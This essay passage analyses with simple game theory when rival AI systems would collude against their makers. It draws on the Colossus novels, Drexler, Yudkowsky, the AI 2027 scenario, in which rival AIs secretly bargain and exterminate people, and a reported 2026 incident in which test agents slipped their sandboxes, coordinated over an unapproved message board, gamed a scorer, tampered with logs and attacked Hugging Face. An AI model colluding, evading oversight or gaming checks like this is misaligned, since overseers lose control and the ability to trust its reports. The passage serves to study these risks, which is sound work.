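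A plain promise to rebel would be worth much less, because a loyal Colossus might make the same promise as a trick. If it lured Guardian into a hopeless revolt, Moscow would lose its defense computer and the United States would benefit. If obeying while Guardian rebels alone is worth 2.8 to Colossus instead of 2, obeying is worth 2 + 0.8*q* on average, and rebelling is better only if *q* is above 2 ÷ 2.2, or about 91 percent. The temptation to betray a partner makes each machine harder to convince and its partner's promises less convincing.

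So cutting the line was a reasonable thing to try. If both machines are still below two-thirds, it keeps them from talking each other into a revolt. But the leaders acted too late, because each machine kept what it had already learned about the other. They also left one channel open without noticing. Each computer exists to watch for the other side's missiles, so a launch is a message it is sure to receive. When Colossus has demanded the line and then fires, Guardian can be fairly confident that it won't be rebelling alone.

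The leaders could also have tried to make obedience more attractive. If a slow link with a person reading every message had raised the value of obeying from 2 to 2.9, a revolt would have been worthwhile only if each machine was at least 97 percent sure that the other would join. The slow speed and supervision would also have made it harder to pass secrets. But this works only if the machines mostly want to exchange information. If they want control of the whole world, a teleprinter would leave the value of obeying well below 2.9.

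### Why would two machines be on the same side?

The table is based on the large assumption that both machines gain from a joint revolt. Two computers have no more reason to side with each other because they are computers than two armies have because they are made up of people. Noessel suggests in Sci-fi interfaces that an AI would find another AI more interesting than people, since the other AI could keep up with it. That might explain why Colossus wants to talk to Guardian, but people find their enemies interesting too, so it doesn't explain why Colossus would trust Guardian.

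Writing about real AI, the American engineer Eric Drexler argues that "collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided", an oracle being an AI that only answers questions. Critics of his wider proposal to build AI as a collection of separate services reply that splitting up a system either loses what makes it intelligent or leaves one part that is dangerous by itself. Drexler answers that they have confused two arguments. His claim about collusion concerns how people arrange the systems, for instance by using many with different training and jobs and restricting what they can tell each other, and doesn't require limiting their intelligence.

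The stag hunt gives Drexler some support. If a revolt needs all ten machines and each decides independently, a machine should join only when the chance that all nine others will join is above two-thirds. It must therefore be about 96 percent sure of each one. A single machine that reports the plan could ruin it for the rest. Colossus and Guardian are close to the worst case for this kind of defense because there are only two of them, they do the same job, they remember everything, and they can communicate privately. Drexler could accept Jones's whole plot and still say that the governments arranged their machines badly.

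Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, thinks better arrangements would eventually stop working. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argued that sufficiently advanced AIs could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, and that a system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. People have to judge a stranger's intentions from what he says and does, but if Guardian could read Colossus's program and work out what it would do, *q* could rise to almost 100 percent without any leaked secrets.

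That would be a powerful advantage, but Guardian has to know that the program it receives is the one Colossus is running, since Colossus could send a fake. Even a genuine copy might not help much, because people can't yet predict everything a large AI system will do by looking inside it, and one AI might have just as much trouble predicting another. So Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for machines far more advanced than any that exist, and Drexler's is more useful until then, if people follow his advice.

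*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a survey published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the ways that groups of AI systems can go wrong into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is when systems with the same goal fail to work together, conflict is when systems with different goals fight over them, and collusion is when systems cooperate in ways people don't want. A communication link between two nuclear defense computers would help them sort out a false alarm, which would otherwise be a case of miscoordination or conflict, but it would also make collusion easier. Forbin's government wanted a machine that could threaten the Soviet Union, so it prepared for conflict, and nobody seems to have asked what would happen if the two computers cooperated.

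Jones could reasonably reply that Colossus and Guardian don't need loyalty to machines in general to join together, because their makers gave them the same aim. If that aim is preventing war, a peace enforced by either machine achieves it for both.

Much depends on how the orders are worded, though. Two computers told to "prevent war" would share a goal, but two told to "defend your country" would have opposed interests despite their identical instructions, like two chess players who both want to win. The President wanted something closer to national defense, but Colossus pursues the prevention of war. Guardian's orders can only be inferred, mostly from how readily it joined Colossus. If Soviet engineers had been more careful and told Guardian to protect only the Soviet Union, it would have had much less reason to fuse with an American computer.

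The leaders also gave the machines a shared grievance by jointly cutting the line that both computers wanted. If Washington had cut it alone, Moscow could have told Guardian that the Americans were to blame. Instead, both machines were in dispute with everybody who could give them orders.

A common aim is harder to find in Ellison's story, since each country presumably built its computer to kill the other countries' people. But a machine that combined the orders to kill the Americans, the Russians and the Chinese would have orders to kill nearly everyone in the warring countries. Ellison doesn't offer this explanation, and it doesn't account for AM's hatred, but it would make the merger a little less mysterious.

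### The deal in *AI 2027*

The closest recent counterpart to Jones's plot is the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. They presented it as their best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI, not as a recommendation, and also wrote a "slowdown" ending. They say they wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking themselves what would happen next.

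In the race ending, an American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese one called DeepCent have both built AIs far more capable than people. Neither AI has the goals its makers intended. By 2029 each has helped its country build a huge stock of advanced weapons, and the two governments, afraid of war, negotiate a peace with their AIs' help. Under the agreement, the two AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them both and whose official job is to uphold the treaty. The leaders can hardly follow the technical details, but they have come to trust their advisers. But the AIs have made their own bargain, and Consensus-1 serves their goals. In 2030, when the robot economy is running out of room and people are in the way, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

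In *AI 2027*, as in Jones's novels, two rival machines reach an understanding that their makers can't follow and then design a more powerful successor. Colossus makes its demands openly and fires missiles when people refuse, so both governments know within days that they have lost control. OpenBrain's AI takes control without threats, through a peace treaty that both governments are glad to sign. It doesn't need a secret line to its rival because the two can communicate through the treaty negotiations. The result is far worse for people than in the novels, where World Control keeps them alive and promises to end famine, because Consensus-1 has no use for them.

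The scenario also weakens the objection about common interests. Its two AIs want different things, but both can gain by dividing the world between them. Suppose everything they might win is worth 100, the American AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 30 of the 100. Fighting is then worth 42 to the American AI and 28 to the Chinese one, so an agreement to split everything 60 to 40 is better for both. Human governments have the same reason to avoid wars, but they have fought many, often because they disagreed about who would win or didn't trust the other side to keep its word.

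*AI 2027 Response*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the two AIs could make this bargain. An AI's values seem to be tied to its whole design, so there may be no practical way to extract them and put them into a successor. Given that uncertainty, the two might prefer to fight. The critique suggests they could instead agree to a kind of Russian roulette, in which chance decides which of them is eliminated. With the figures above, a draw that the American AI wins 60 percent of the time is worth 60 to it and 40 to its rival, the same as the split, without any need to blend their values.

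After the draw, the loser still has its weapons and very little to lose by breaking the agreement. In *AI 2027*, the two AIs deal with a similar problem by designing hardware that runs only the successor, so neither side can secretly keep its old system going. That is possible, but it would be hard for two machines that distrust each other, since each would have to be sure the other hadn't hidden something in the chips. Jones's machines have an easier problem, because if they want the same peace, neither has much to gain by cheating.

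AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) moves away from the earlier idea of one dominant American company and gives OpenBrain two strong competitors that are only a month behind it. Having more rivals could help people, because any of the AIs might gain by exposing the others. But it also gives each AI more possible partners, and two of them might combine against the third without caring what happens to people.

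All of this is fiction too, even if it was meant as a prediction. It shows that a deal between rival AIs can be described in some detail without an obvious contradiction, but not that such a deal is likely.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

There is now some real evidence about AI systems joining together without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the agents' behavior.

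*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents running in separate sandboxes, closed-off computing environments that should have kept them apart. The agents communicated anyway, over a message board that nobody had approved. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then worked together for days on ways to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. In a report published in August, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 700 agents that joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

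These agents had a much easier problem than Colossus and Guardian. One developer had made them all and given them the same kind of task, so a trick that helped one could help the others. They probably also had good grounds for predicting each other, because an agent that is inclined to cheat can reasonably guess that a very similar agent is too. Nor does a lone cheat risk a nuclear war. If the 0 in the earlier table becomes 1.5, because failing alone costs little, rebelling pays whenever

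3*q* + 1.5 × (1 − *q*) > 2,

which needs a *q* of only one-third. Cheap failures make coordination easier, and most AI agents today can fail very cheaply.

We can learn almost nothing from the incident about whether American and Chinese systems would trust each other, since no rival state's machine took part. The agents broke into a company to get a better result on a test, not to rule anyone, but this is the kind of modest goal that Omohundro and Bostrom had warned about. The incident is more worrying than Jones's plot in one way, because OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate even though the company had meant to keep them separate. In the plot, Forbin's government had to agree to connect Colossus and could see the line it had opened.

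The investigation had limits. According to the report's opening, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reprinted, three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had taken out nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report still objected that the company had set very restrictive terms for access, and wanted something closer to the independent inquiries that follow plane crashes. The objection seems fair, though the findings embarrassed OpenAI enough that they are hard to see as a whitewash.

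The same discussion quotes an agent that suspected another agent of uploading malicious data and decided not to take part. Around 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined the attack at Hugging Face, although some of them may not have known about it. The attack went ahead with the other 700, whereas Colossus would have had no other partner if Guardian had refused.
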